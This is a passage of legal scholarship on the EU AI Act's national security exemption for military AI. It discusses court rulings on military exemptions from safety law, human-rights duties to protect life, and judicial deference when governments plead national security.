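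In *B.K. v Slovenia*, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied EU law inside the army. A Slovenian non-commissioned officer had to spend one week a month on guard duty at his barracks, and he sued for full pay for the hours when he was on call but not working. EU working-time law does not prevent a state from paying less for those hours, according to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-742/19* (2021). The more important question, which Slovenia's courts had raised, was whether the rules covered soldiers at all. The judges refused to exclude members of the armed forces "in their entirety and permanently", as Agence Europe's *Court specifies cases in which the working time directive does not apply* reported.

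The judges instead excluded particular activities from the working-time rules. The rules do not apply during military operations or the training that prepares soldiers for them, in exceptional emergencies, where the work is too specialised for the army to rotate staff, or where applying them would inevitably harm actual operations. Guarding a barracks in peacetime might meet none of these conditions. The judges could draw these distinctions because the legislation excluded the armed forces only where the nature of their work "inevitably" conflicted with the rules. The AI Act's exemption does not require such a conflict.

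The CJEU took a similar approach to data protection in Case C-33/22, decided in January 2024. A committee of the Austrian parliament was investigating political influence over the country's domestic intelligence service. It heard an undercover police officer as a witness and published his full name, although he had asked it not to. The committee argued that its work concerned national security and so fell outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The court held that the exclusion covers only processing that state authorities carry out to safeguard national security, or in activities of the same category. It found that parliamentary scrutiny of an intelligence service is not, in itself, such an activity.

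This distinction could be useful for AI regulation. Inspecting how a defence supplier stores its models is not a national security activity merely because the supplier's own work is. To exclude the inspection from EU law, a government would have to show that the inspection itself served national security.

### The Jason reactor

The most important precedent against a narrow reading also comes from safety law. From 1962 to 1996 the British Ministry of Defence ran a small nuclear reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, to train staff and do research for the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines. When the ministry dismantled Jason, the European Commission asked for data on the plan to dispose of the radioactive waste.

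The Commission relied on Article 37 of the 1957 Euratom Treaty on nuclear energy. The article requires states to send the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that it can judge whether the plan could contaminate another country. Britain replied that the treaty covered only civilian uses of nuclear energy. The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation was an indivisible aim that had to cover every source of danger, including military reactors.

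Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed largely agreed with the Commission. He advised the judges that Britain had to provide the data unless disclosure would compromise its essential security interests, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. His approach would have kept the safety duty and let the state justify each departure from it.

In April 2005 the European Court of Justice, as the CJEU was then called, dismissed the Commission's case. The judges compared the Euratom Treaty with the treaty establishing the European Economic Community, which the same states had signed on the same day. The Economic Community treaty had exceptions to protect the states' defence interests, but the Euratom Treaty had none. The judges concluded that the Euratom signatories had seen no need for exceptions because the treaty did not cover military activities. The court therefore exempted all military activities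 from the Euratom Treaty, even though the treaty did not mention an exemption.

The Commission's losing argument is close to the one that supporters of AI safety rules would make. If thieves copy a model that can help attack a power grid, the damage does not depend on whether the developer made the model for an army or for the public. The judges held that this treaty gave the Commission no power over military reactors, though they did not dismiss the danger. They suggested that the Commission could "possibly" obtain the information under another treaty, for which, NEI Magazine noted, it would need the support of the member states' ministers. In 2006, after Britain had repaired the damaged nuclear submarine HMS *Tireless* in Gibraltar, the court likewise held that EU rules on informing the public about radiological emergencies did not cover military reactors.

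The reasoning in the Jason case does not apply directly to the AI Act, because the EU adopted the Act under a treaty that, unlike the one in Jason, contains defence exceptions. The helicopter and guard duty cases show that military activity is not automatically outside that treaty. But unlike the Jason claimants, AI claimants must overcome an exclusion in the legal text. The Jason ruling also shows that the CJEU does not extend a safety law to the military when it thinks the drafters left the military out, even if military and civilian uses pose the same danger to the public.

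National regulators can still act where EU law does not. A private company, AWE Management, ran Britain's atomic weapons sites, which did only military work. Estates Gazette reported that an English court rejected a challenge under the Euratom rules to the company's waste authorisations. But a British statute still required the company to get those authorisations from the Environment Agency, a civilian regulator, so secrecy does not make outside safety supervision impossible.

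### Systems and models

Judges could read the AI Act's security exemption narrowly without overruling anyone, because it covers only "AI systems" and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A model is the trained network that produces text, images or code, while a system is a product, such as a chat application, that combines a model with an interface and other software. According to the Act's preamble, a model is not a system on its own.

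The duties on an AI system depend mostly on its use, so a program that ranks job applicants faces stricter rules than one that recommends films. The heaviest duties on a model depend instead on its capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, however customers use it.

Other paragraphs of Article 2 suggest that the choice of words matters. The exclusions for scientific research and for development before release both mention "AI systems or AI models", while the exemption for military and security uses mentions only systems. A judge who reads exceptions strictly could conclude that lawmakers knew how to exempt models and did not do so here. A simpler explanation is that nobody may have updated the exemption after the governments largely settled its wording in 2022. Negotiators did not agree the final rules on general-purpose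 models until December 2023.

A government would rely instead on the sentence in Article 2(3) that protects the states' powers over national security, arguing that these powers mean little if officials in Brussels can demand documents about the model inside an exempt weapon. This is a serious objection to duties that involve disclosure, but a much weaker one to a duty to protect a model from theft, which serves the government's interests too. The recital that defends the exemption also gives no reason to let a supplier store a dangerous model carelessly, since it is about how armed forces and security services use AI.

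The CJEU has not yet ruled on this question. The wording favours the claimant and is her best argument within the Act. However, it does not help her with a model that is never placed on the EU market, because the Act's duties on models apply only to providers that place one there.

### Three ways for a ministry to get a model

Suppose a company sells a chat assistant built on a frontier model to the public, and a defence ministry buys a licence to use the same model. The company keeps all its duties because the model is on the market, and the ministry benefits from the company's testing and security work like any other customer. The ministry's own use is exempt, so the ministry need not follow the rules for deployers even if it uses the model for something the Act would otherwise treat as high-risk.

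If the ministry's assistant leaves the network it is supposed to stay on, the company may have to report a serious incident to the Commission but may not know that one has occurred. The ministry can refuse to tell the company, and Article 346 lets a state withhold information from the EU if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The safety rules would still apply to the model, but the Commission would have to apply them without evidence from some of the model's riskiest uses.

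Suppose the company adapts the model for the ministry. It trains the model further on classified documents, removes the refusals that stop the public version from helping with cyberattacks, and delivers the result only to the ministry. The system that soldiers use is clearly exempt, so the dispute would be about whether the model is exempt too.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its provider trains further is still the same model. The company's duties would therefore continue for the classified version, and the Act's wording supports this because it exempts only systems. The company would answer that it had made a specifically military product, as a manufacturer might when it substantially modifies a turntable for an army. A court could compromise by keeping the duties to test and secure the model while excusing the company from sending classified documents to the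 Commission. The Act does not provide for this compromise, so judges would have to base it on the rule that exceptions are read strictly and on the states' protected powers.

This result would also be easy to avoid. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Most adaptations use far less. If the ministry hired a defence contractor to do the same retraining, the contractor would probably have no duties for the model, and the original developer would be responsible only for the version it had released. Even where the duties apply, only the Commission can enforce them against model providers, and it would have to be willing to confront a supplier to a member state's defence ministry.

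In the third case, the ministry trains a model with its own staff and computers and gives it to nobody. The duties on models do not apply because the ministry never places the model on the market. Lawmakers wrote no security exemption for models, but the ministry does not need one here, so a court ruling that the existing exemption covers only systems would make no difference. The distinction in *Privacy International* leads to the same result, because the state acts directly and imposes no duty on a company.

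The exemption still matters for the systems that the ministry builds on its model, because the ministry would otherwise count as the provider of any system it puts into service for its own use. A targeting system is exempt, but a program that ranks applicants for civilian office jobs at the ministry may not be, since *B.K.* shows that the CJEU looks at the activity and not just the institution. If the ministry later licensed the model to a software company, the duties on models would start then, after the model had been trained and used.

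## Can courts demand safeguards where AI law imposes none?

Even a narrow reading of the AI Act's exemption does nothing for someone who fears a model that an army trains for itself and never sells. She would have to find a duty to protect her outside the Act, and human rights law is the obvious place to look. But proportionality review does not suit her complaint well, for these reasons:

1. Proportionality review tests an interference with a right.
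2. An exemption from a safety rule interferes with nobody directly, since nobody had a right to a safety test before the rule existed.
3. The test therefore has nothing to grip, however poor the reasons for the exemption.

Both premises are true of most cases, but each has exceptions.

### Can a missing rule interfere with a right?

An untested model on a defence ministry's computers has not yet harmed anyone, and if thieves copy it and use it to attack a hospital, the thieves cause the harm.

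The claimant could reply that the state created the danger by commissioning the model. Germany's highest court faced a similar question in *Chemical Weapons Storage* (1987), a case about American nerve gas in West Germany. The court did not decide whether the risk that remains when an arms depot follows the safety rules is serious enough to encroach on the right to life, but it held that existing statutes would authorise any such encroachment. A risk the state creates might therefore count as an encroachment, but no claimant has yet won on that basis in a case about weapons.

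The German Federal Constitutional Court went further in its 2021 climate order. Germany's climate statute allowed generous emissions until 2030. This did not restrict the young complainants at the time, but the judges held that it already threatened their freedom, because the state would have to restrict them drastically later to stay within its climate target. Of all the rulings on the subject, this comes closest to treating a lax rule as an interference. But the judges could rely on a rough estimate of how much more Germany could emit and on a constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life, whereas nobody can calculate how a military AI model left untested today will restrict people's freedom in 2035.

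The four-stage proportionality test requires an interference with a right, but courts also have a test for a state's failure to act. The European Court of Human Rights recognises positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right, and asks whether the state has struck a fair balance between the individual and the community. German law prohibits too little protection (*Untermaßverbot*), the counterpart of its rule against excessive interference.

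The two tests put very different demands on a government. In Alexy's example, someone forbidden to drown a man must refrain from every way of doing it, but someone required to rescue a drowning man can choose whether to swim out, throw a lifebelt or send a boat. Similarly, a claimant who challenges an interference can win by pointing to a milder measure that would work as well, but a claimant who wants protection has to show that what the state did was inadequate. Pointing to a better safeguard is not enough, because the state may choose any adequate one.

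### The Charter and the Convention

Challenging the exemption itself is harder still. Under Article 51, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds member states only when they implement EU law. A ministry that runs an exempt system is not implementing the AI Act, so the exemption removes the Charter's protection along with the Act's duties, unless some other EU law, such as the data protection rules, covers what the ministry does. Article 51 also provides that the Charter does not extend the field in which EU law applies, so the claimant cannot use the Charter's right to life to widen the Act.

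The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's own institutions, so a claimant could argue that Parliament and the Council breached it by adopting the AI Act's national security exemption. That argument is difficult to bring to court, because a private person can challenge EU legislation directly only if it concerns her individually, and only within about two months of publication. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji sued over the EU's emissions targets, and the CJEU refused to hear them because climate change affects everyone. A challenge based on the risk of a frontier model leaking could fail for the same reason, since a leak would also threaten everyone. The claimant could instead ask a national court to refer the question to the CJEU, but she would need a live case whose result depended on the exemption. She would then have to persuade the judges to extend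 a safety law to armed forces, which its drafters deliberately excluded.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for security. Article 1 obliges each state to secure the Convention's rights to everyone within its jurisdiction, and soldiers and spies act for the state as other officials do. The Convention mentions national security mainly as one of the aims for which a state may limit rights such as privacy. Article 2, which protects the right to life, has no such clause. In a war or an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, Article 15 lets a state suspend some obligations as far as the situation strictly requires, but not the right to life, except for deaths that result from lawful acts of war.

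A government could not defend itself before the European Court of Human Rights by saying that the AI Act does not cover its army. The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so the claimant would sue her own state. She would argue that it lacked adequate safeguards of its own, and the court would not need to decide whether the AI Act's exemption was valid.

### A rubbish tip and two weapons programmes

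The leading case on dangerous activities is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. According to Quimbee's *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*, a 1991 report found that the site broke Turkish regulations and exposed residents to several hazards. In 1993 a methane explosion there caused a landslide of refuse that killed 39 people, including nine members of his family.

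The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. The duty to protect life covers any activity, public or private, that could endanger it, especially dangerous industrial activities. A state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities, and require those in charge to take practical precautions. It must also inform the public and have procedures for finding faults. These duties are very close to what the AI Act requires of model developers, and the judges derived them from one sentence in the Convention protecting everyone's right to life. It is less certain that they would count developing an AI model as a "dangerous activity", because a model is dangerous mostly through what people may do with it, whereas methane can explode without anyone misusing it.

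The Court applies these duties to the armed forces too, as a case about Britain's nuclear weapons tests shows. In *LCB v United Kingdom* (1998), a woman with leukaemia complained that the government should have warned her parents about radiation and monitored her health. Her father had served in the Royal Air Force and was present at four nuclear tests at Christmas Island, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database. The judges asked whether the state had done all that could be required of it to prevent her life from being avoidably put at risk, and did not suggest that weapons tests were exempt from this duty.

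She lost on the evidence. The state had to act on its own initiative only if the information it had at the time suggested that her father's exposure was likely to create a real risk to her health. She could not prove that he had been exposed, and the judges were not satisfied that a father's exposure caused leukaemia in children he had later.

Test veterans had more success when they asked for information. In *McGinley and Egan v United Kingdom* (1998), also about Christmas Island, the Court held that a government engaged in hazardous activities that might have hidden effects on health must give the people involved an effective way to obtain the relevant records. The two veterans lost because they had not used the procedure available to them. Thomas Roche took part in mustard gas and nerve gas tests at the Porton Down research establishment in 1962 and 1963 and believed that they had ruined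 his health. In *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the Court found that Britain had violated his right to private life because he had no procedure through which he could learn enough to assess the risk. The Council of Europe's ministers closed the case in *Resolution CM/ResDH(2009)20* (2009), after examining what Britain had done to comply.

Roche also argued that he had been denied access to a court, because British law then barred soldiers from suing the armed forces for injuries in service once a minister certified that the injury qualified for a pension. The court rejected this argument by nine votes to eight. It held that, because of the immunity, English law had never given him a right to sue, so there was no right for the fair trial guarantee to protect. A government could defend the AI exemption in the same way, by arguing that the law never created a duty towards the claimant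 and so cannot have deprived her of its enforcement. But the eight dissenting judges rejected this reasoning even for soldiers.

### Dangers that threaten everyone

Öneryıldız's family lived beside the tip, and Roche breathed the gas. A dangerous AI model has no comparable group of people directly exposed to it. The European Court of Human Rights has been strict with people who complain about a risk before anything has happened. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), residents near the Mühleberg nuclear power station wanted a court to review the station's new licence. They failed because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent.

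Climate change led the judges to reconsider how to treat a danger that threatens everyone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), four elderly women and an association they belonged to complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions. The Court's summary, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, reports that the Convention includes a right to effective state protection from the serious adverse effects of climate change on life, health and well-being. The state must set binding targets and a timetable and keep to them. It has little freedom over whether to commit itself, but much more over how to reach the targets. Switzerland had not set a limit for its total emissions and had missed its 2020 target.

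The four women could not sue in their own names. An individual must show that she is intensely exposed to the danger and has a pressing need for protection, which the judges described as an especially high threshold. The association could sue because it was lawfully established, worked to protect people whose lives or health were threatened by climate change, and was qualified to represent them. The judges said they allowed this because of the special features of climate change, and they kept the rule that nobody may sue simply on behalf of the public.

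An association that campaigns on AI safety would ask for the same treatment. In its favour, the danger from a leaked model is also spread across the population, may be irreversible and may fall on people too young to vote. But the judges in the climate case had decades of reports from an intergovernmental scientific panel, measured warming, and emissions targets that the states had accepted by treaty. No treaty sets a security standard for military models. Judge Tim Eicke thought his colleagues had gone too far even on climate by creating a new right with no basis in the Convention. Judges who share that view will not want to extend the ruling to AI.

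### Reactors, nerve gas and drones in Germany

Germany's Constitutional Court derives the state's duties to protect from Article 2(2) of the constitution, which guarantees the right to life and physical integrity, and has applied them to several hazardous technologies.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a farmer living within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor that would use plutonium challenged its licence. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every precaution that current science and technology required. The judges upheld the Act. They accepted that some risk always remains, but the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the greater the possible harm, the lower that probability had to be. Where the future was uncertain, courts should not replace the judgement of parliament and government with their own. But all state bodies had a duty to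 make every effort to recognise dangers in time, and to act if those dangers became probable.

The principle that the state must look for dangers before they are certain is useful to anyone worried about frontier AI. Exempting developers from testing their models makes those dangers harder to find. But the judges had less reason to worry about Kalkar because the statute already required the best available protection. No such statute covers military AI models.

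The nerve gas case tested how far the duty applies when defence and secrecy are involved. The complainants lived and worked two to 33 kilometres from places where they believed American forces kept chemical weapons, with at least 1,000 tons of sarin and VX in all. The German government knew the locations but refused to disclose them. The complainants wanted the weapons removed, or at least proper safety measures and a hearing for local people.

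The judges held that the claimants needed to show only that they might be affected, since otherwise secrecy would deprive people of legal protection. This would help someone who suspects that a ministry is running a dangerous model but cannot prove it.

The complainants then had to show that the authorities had taken no protective measures at all, or only measures that were plainly unsuitable or completely inadequate. They failed because the government had described its safety inspections in some detail, and they had neither answered that account nor named any incident that harmed or endangered the public. They also could not object to what might happen in a war, because the right to life did not protect the population from the effects of lawfully using weapons against an attacker.

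The ruling also dealt with a defence exemption from a safety law. Germany's pollution control act applied to munitions depots, including those of the American forces, but the defence minister could exempt them for compelling reasons of defence or to meet international obligations. Even then, the minister had to take protection against harmful effects into account. Because of these conditions, the judges upheld the power, even though it let the state expose people to a higher risk from a military installation than from a civilian one. The AI Act's exemption has no such conditions. German judges could not strike it down on that ground, but they could ask whether German law protects the public in some other way.

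Another part of the judges' reasoning does not carry over to AI. They rejected the complainants' demand for a hearing partly because stored shells are "passive" and armies had decades of experience with them, which made the safety questions simpler than those of a nuclear power station. A model that can act on a computer network is not passive, and armies have only a few years' experience with such models.

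Seven judges joined the decision. The eighth, Ernst Gottfried Mahrenholz, would have held that the government had violated its duty to protect, because only the federal authorities knew where the gas was and so the regional authorities could not plan for a disaster. He proposed that the government tell the regional authorities in confidence, which would have let them prepare an evacuation while keeping the locations from the public.

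More recently the same court applied the duty to software. Its ruling on *IT security vulnerabilities* (2021) concerned police who watch suspects by exploiting software flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Criminals can also exploit any flaw the police keep open. The court held that the state must help protect computer systems from attacks by third parties and needs a legal framework for handling such flaws. The complaint failed because the complainants had not shown that the existing rules were inadequate. The ruling is still the closest precedent for AI, since a government whose military model finds software flaws would face the same conflict between using a flaw and having it repaired.

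The Ramstein judgment of July 2025 extended the duty beyond Germany's borders. American forces used a satellite relay station at their air base in Ramstein to control armed drones, and had told the German government of their plans in 2010 and 2011. Two Yemeni men whose relatives died in a drone strike in 2012 wanted Germany to stop the station being used this way. The case note *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner, 2026) explains that the judges distinguished a general mandate to protect, which nobody can enforce, from a concrete duty, which a person can. The mandate becomes a concrete duty towards people abroad when there is both a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law (*Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

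As Frau and Brunner read the judgment, the Ramstein relay station was enough of a connection, but the complainants lost because the judges saw no serious danger of systematic violations. The judges gave great weight to the German government's view of the law, as long as it was tenable, and they considered the American interpretation of the law of war tenable. The German Federal Constitutional Court (1983) had earlier held that Germany's responsibility generally ends where the will of an independent foreign state shapes the event. The Ramstein judgment allows a narrow exception to that rule.

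A Palestinian from Gaza challenged German export licences for tank parts to Israel after attacks had killed his wife and baby daughter. In February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint. Lilian Löwenbrück and Alina Pucko, whose organisation supported him, object in Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) that the judges took the existence of a licensing law as proof of protection and did not examine whether officials applied it. Their criticism is partisan but fair on this point, because a licensing law protects people only if it is enforced. Applicants won only five of the 26 European cases on arms transfers counted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Arms Trade Litigation before the German Federal Constitutional Court*.

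If a government can defend itself by pointing to a legal framework, as the arms export decision suggests, then a government without one is in a weaker position. The AI Act's national security exemption may have left much of Europe without such a framework for AI.

### What a claimant would have to prove

Suppose a woman in an EU country sues her government over a frontier model that its defence ministry uses. She relies on the right to life, first in her country's constitutional court and then in the European Court of Human Rights. In both courts, judges would expect her to establish a real and known risk, a connection between that risk and her, a missing safeguard, and jurisdiction.

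**A real and known risk.** The claimant could prove that governments know about this kind of risk. The AI Act's preamble lists what the most capable models might do, including making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop and helping with cyberattacks, and the member states' ministers approved that text. The leukaemia case failed partly because the state had not known enough, but here its knowledge is in writing. She would find it much harder to prove anything about the ministry's own model, whereas Turkey had a report on the specific rubbish tip two years before the explosion. If the ministry licenses a public model, she can use the developer's published safety reports. If it has trained or heavily adapted one, any test results are secret, and there may be none.

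Existing evidence cannot establish a connection between the danger and an individual claimant. She is no more exposed to a leaked model than anyone else in the country, and the Swiss women in *KlimaSeniorinnen* could not sue in their own names even though heatwaves kill more elderly women than other people. An association might try, if the judges agreed to extend that climate ruling. Some people are closer to the danger, such as soldiers who work beside an autonomous vehicle during trials. Like the applicant in *Roche v United Kingdom*, they could at least demand information about the risks to their own health.

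Her evidence that a safeguard is missing is stronger than it looks, because the AI Act sets out what lawmakers think developers should do about these dangers, and she can ask what does the same for the ministry's model. If her state has no rules on military AI, her case fits the German formula of no protective measures. The government would reply that it has secrecy laws, security standards for military networks, and contracts with suppliers. These protect against theft, but none of them requires anyone to test what the model can do. A judge who followed the nerve gas ruling would probably still accept them unless she could show that they were plainly useless, and the details she would need to show this are classified.

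**Jurisdiction.** A claimant can sue the state she lives in without difficulty. A foreigner harmed by the same model would have to meet the Ramstein conditions in Germany, and would probably fail at the European Court of Human Rights. On the day of the Swiss judgment, that court held in *Duarte Agostinho* that young people in Portugal could not sue 32 other states over their emissions. If an American company builds the model and keeps it in the United States, even a claimant suing her own state can complain only about what that state does with the model.

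Her position would change if criminals stole the model from a contractor and used it to disable a hospital's computers, and her husband died in intensive care. She would then plainly be a victim. If an inspector had warned the ministry about the contractor's security, her case would resemble Öneryıldız, although she would still have to prove that the theft made the attack possible. The Court could then find that the state should have had rules on the security and supervision of such models. The state would have to adopt such rules, in a form of its choosing, but the AI Act's exemption would stay in force.

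## How far do judges defer when a government pleads national security?

Even if a court agrees to hear a complaint about military AI, the government will answer that the matter concerns national security. That answer can defeat a claimant in four ways. She may be unable to prove that a secret programme affected her, the government may withhold its evidence from her, the judges may accept the government's facts and forecasts with little scrutiny, or they may refuse to judge the subject at all. Judges defer when they give weight to the government's judgement in place of their own. American judges have their own doctrines of deference, but courts in Europe, Britain and India have faced the same four problems.

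### Who may sue over secret conduct

The European Court of Human Rights normally hears only applicants who can show that a measure directly affected them, which people under secret surveillance usually cannot do.

In *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights let a Russian publisher challenge the security service's access to mobile calls without proving that anyone had intercepted his. The government had argued that nobody had, and that he had no proof otherwise. The court asked whether the law could apply to him, either because it targeted a group he belonged to or because it covered every user of a service. It also asked whether Russia offered an effective remedy to people who suspected surveillance. Because Russia did not, he didn't have to show that he was at any particular risk. Where effective remedies exist, an applicant must show that something about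 his own situation exposes him to surveillance.

In *Klass*, the European Court of Human Rights first let people challenge secret surveillance without proving they had been targeted, because otherwise a state could take away the right to privacy simply by keeping people unaware of the violation. The Court registry's *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025) lists later cases against Bulgaria, Poland and Sweden in which the Court applied the rule.

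Anyone whose messages an intelligence service might feed to an AI model could rely on *Zakharov*, but the case is less useful to someone who fears an untested military model. The Court treats the threat of surveillance as an interference because people speak less freely when they think the state may be listening, and an untested model has no comparable effect. The German judges in the nerve gas case were more generous to people worried about a secret danger, but those claimants lived near the suspected depots.

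### Evidence the claimant cannot see

A man known in court papers as PQ came to Hungary in 2005 as a professional footballer. He has two Hungarian children with his Hungarian partner. When he applied for a settlement permit in 2020, a security agency, the Constitutional Protection Office, stated without giving reasons that he threatened national security. Its opinion bound the immigration authority, which refused the permit, ordered him to leave and banned him from returning for ten years. Neither he nor the immigration officials could see the information behind the opinion.

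The Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU citizenship* (2026) summarises the *Bukla* judgment of 16 July, in which the court found Hungary's procedure for expelling PQ contrary to EU law. Immigration officials must be able to examine PQ's circumstances and decide whether expelling him is proportionate, so an unexplained opinion cannot bind them. He must also learn the essence of the grounds against him and be able to use it in court. Hungary pointed to a public prosecutor who could read the file, but the judges found this insufficient because the prosecutor could not tell PQ what it contained.

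The ruling still lets a government withhold classified information, but the government may lose the case as a result. EU law does not require the national court to check whether officials classified the information properly, or to give the claimant access to it. However, the court must be able to draw conclusions from the authorities' refusal to disclose their grounds, and to judge the decision only on the grounds and evidence they have shared with it.

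The same rule would be valuable in a dispute over AI, because a judge could infer that nobody had tested a model if the ministry refused to say whether anyone had. However, *Bukla* applies only where EU law does, and PQ came within EU law because his children are EU citizens. Someone complaining about a system that the AI Act exempts would first need another EU rule that covered her case.

British judges can hold closed hearings and rely on secret evidence that the claimant and her lawyers never see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, argues on the claimant's behalf but generally cannot discuss the secret material with her. Under a 2013 statute, the judge cannot order disclosure that would damage national security. Solicitor News' *High Court rejects further Green Hearings disclosure* describes a ruling in which Mrs Justice Farbey confirmed this.

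Where the right to a fair trial applies, a claimant may be entitled to a summary full enough for her to answer the main allegations. But the right does not cover every state power. A British national in a Syrian camp with her children challenged the Foreign Secretary's refusal to give them consular help. In January 2026 the High Court held that she was not entitled to such a summary, because consular help belongs to a "hard core" of state powers that the right does not cover (*Hard core public authority prerogatives and disclosure in national security cases* (2026)). A government would probably argue that its choice of military systems also belongs to that hard core.

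Special advocates also depend on the government's good behaviour. According to Matrix Chambers' *Judgment on Government Legal Department Removal of Sensitive Material from Special Advocate* (2026), government legal staff entered a special advocate's office in January 2026 and took documents, some of them legally privileged, from her safe. She had used the documents successfully in closed hearings against the Home Office. Judges in closed hearings must trust what officials tell them, and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has given courts misleading evidence.

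### A sealed file in Kerala

India's Supreme Court has gone further than the British courts in testing whether secrecy itself is proportionate. MediaOne, a Kerala news channel, had held a broadcasting permit since 2011. In January 2022 the information ministry revoked the permit because the home ministry had denied the channel security clearance. The home ministry refused to give reasons "as a matter of policy".

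The Kerala High Court upheld the ban after reading a sealed file that the channel's lawyers never saw. Two of its judges conceded that the file did not reveal the nature and gravity of the problem, but still found clear indications that renewing the permit would affect state security. The Supreme Court read the same file in March 2022 and suspended the ban.

In *Madhyamam Broadcasting Limited v Union of India* (2023), Chief Justice Dhananjaya Chandrachud of the Supreme Court of India applied proportionality review to the government's secrecy. He accepted that confidentiality and national security were legitimate aims, then looked for less restrictive ways to protect them. One was public interest immunity, under which a judge decides whether the government may withhold a document. If it is withheld, neither side may rely on it. SCC Online reports that the court found this less restrictive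 than a sealed file and held that the government had breached the broadcaster's right to a fair hearing. British courts also use public interest immunity, but Blackstone Chambers notes that a reviewing court works from the public authority's own assessment of the harm disclosure would cause.

The court also examined the reasons for the ban. The intelligence agencies had objected to the shareholders' supposed sympathy for Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamic organisation, and to the channel's critical coverage of the government, according to The Quint's *With The MediaOne Ruling, The Top Court Has Stood Up*. India had not banned the organisation, and the judges held that criticism of government policy did not justify restricting the press. The danger was also hard to believe because the government had renewed one of the channel's permits in 2019, after threatening in 2016 to revoke them for the same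 lack of clearance.

Chandrachud asked whether the file contained material from which a reasonable person would draw the home ministry's conclusion, without claiming to know better than the ministry what national security requires. The government failed this modest test because its file contained so little. The High Court had read the same pages and deferred because the government had invoked national security.

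### Facts and forecasts in Britain

British courts have given the fullest reasons for deferring to ministers on the size of a threat. In *Rehman* (2001), the Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani man as a danger to national security. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he did not have to prove every allegation to the usual standard, because the question was how dangerous the man might be in future. Lord Hoffmann wrote in a postscript, added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that such decisions need a legitimacy that only people answerable to voters can give.

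Three years later the same court ruled against the government over foreign terrorism suspects held at Belmarsh prison in London. A 2001 statute let the Home Secretary detain them without trial if he could not deport them, for example because they would face torture. Such detention would normally breach the right to liberty, so Britain had suspended that right under the Convention's emergency clause, which allows only measures the situation strictly requires.

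Lord Bingham gave great weight to the ministers' view that an emergency existed, because it depended on predicting what people around the world might do. He gave less weight to their view that detention was necessary. British suspects who posed the same kind of threat remained free, and a foreign suspect could leave prison if another country would take him, then go on plotting there. Kundnani's *Law Lords rule ‘terror detentions’ discriminatory and disproportionate* quotes the judgment's finding that the law detained "some but not all those who present the same risk". The judges could see this inconsistency from the statute and the government's own arguments, without weighing any intelligence. Eight of the nine ruled for the detainees. Lord Hoffmann, who had urged deference in *Rehman*, was the only one to deny that there was an emergency.

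The Treasury lost for a similar reason in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). It had forbidden British financial firms to deal with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. Five of the UK Supreme Court's nine judges found the order arbitrary and disproportionate because the Treasury could not explain why it had singled out this bank when comparable banks posed the same risk. The four dissenters would have allowed the Treasury a wide margin of discretion. Six judges also held that the Treasury should have warned the bank and let it respond before making the order. The court had held a closed hearing, but the secret material added nothing to what the judges already knew (UK Human Rights Blog (2013)).

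More recent British cases favour the government. Shamima Begum left London for Syria as a schoolgirl and joined the Islamic State group, and the Home Secretary took away her citizenship in 2019. The Court of Appeal ruled that she must be allowed back to fight her case, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *R (on the application of Begum) v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021). It held that the lower court had made its own assessment of national security without relevant evidence and had wrongly assumed that a fair hearing must always prevail over public safety. Her appeal would have to wait until she could take part without endangering the public, however long that took.

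The fullest explanation is in the UK Supreme Court's *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), about another woman who lost her citizenship after living under ISIL in Syria. She wanted the specialist tribunal that hears such appeals to decide for itself whether she had supported ISIL. Lord Reed replied that assessing a risk differs from finding a fact. He borrowed an example in which officials in 1940 receive five unconfirmed sightings of possible enemy bombers. Each sighting is probably wrong, but the officials should still sound the air-raid warning, because a raid is a real possibility and would be disastrous.

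The tribunal must therefore ask whether the evidence as a whole gives the minister a rational basis for the decision. If it thought a woman had probably never been to Syria, that alone would not win her appeal, but she would win if there was no real possibility that she had been there and the minister's case depended on her having gone. The tribunal still decides other questions for itself, such as whether the order would leave her stateless and how her absence would affect her children. But when it weighs the children's interests against national security, it has to use the minister's estimate of the danger.

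The court took a similar approach to sanctions on Russia in 2025, in appeals by the businessman Eugene Shvidler and the owner of a yacht detained in London. It applied the four-stage proportionality test and upheld the measures (Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions designations in conjoined appeals*). Judges must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, but must give special weight to the assessments of officials with particular expertise. Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* reports that Lord Leggatt expressed "profound" disagreement with his colleagues.

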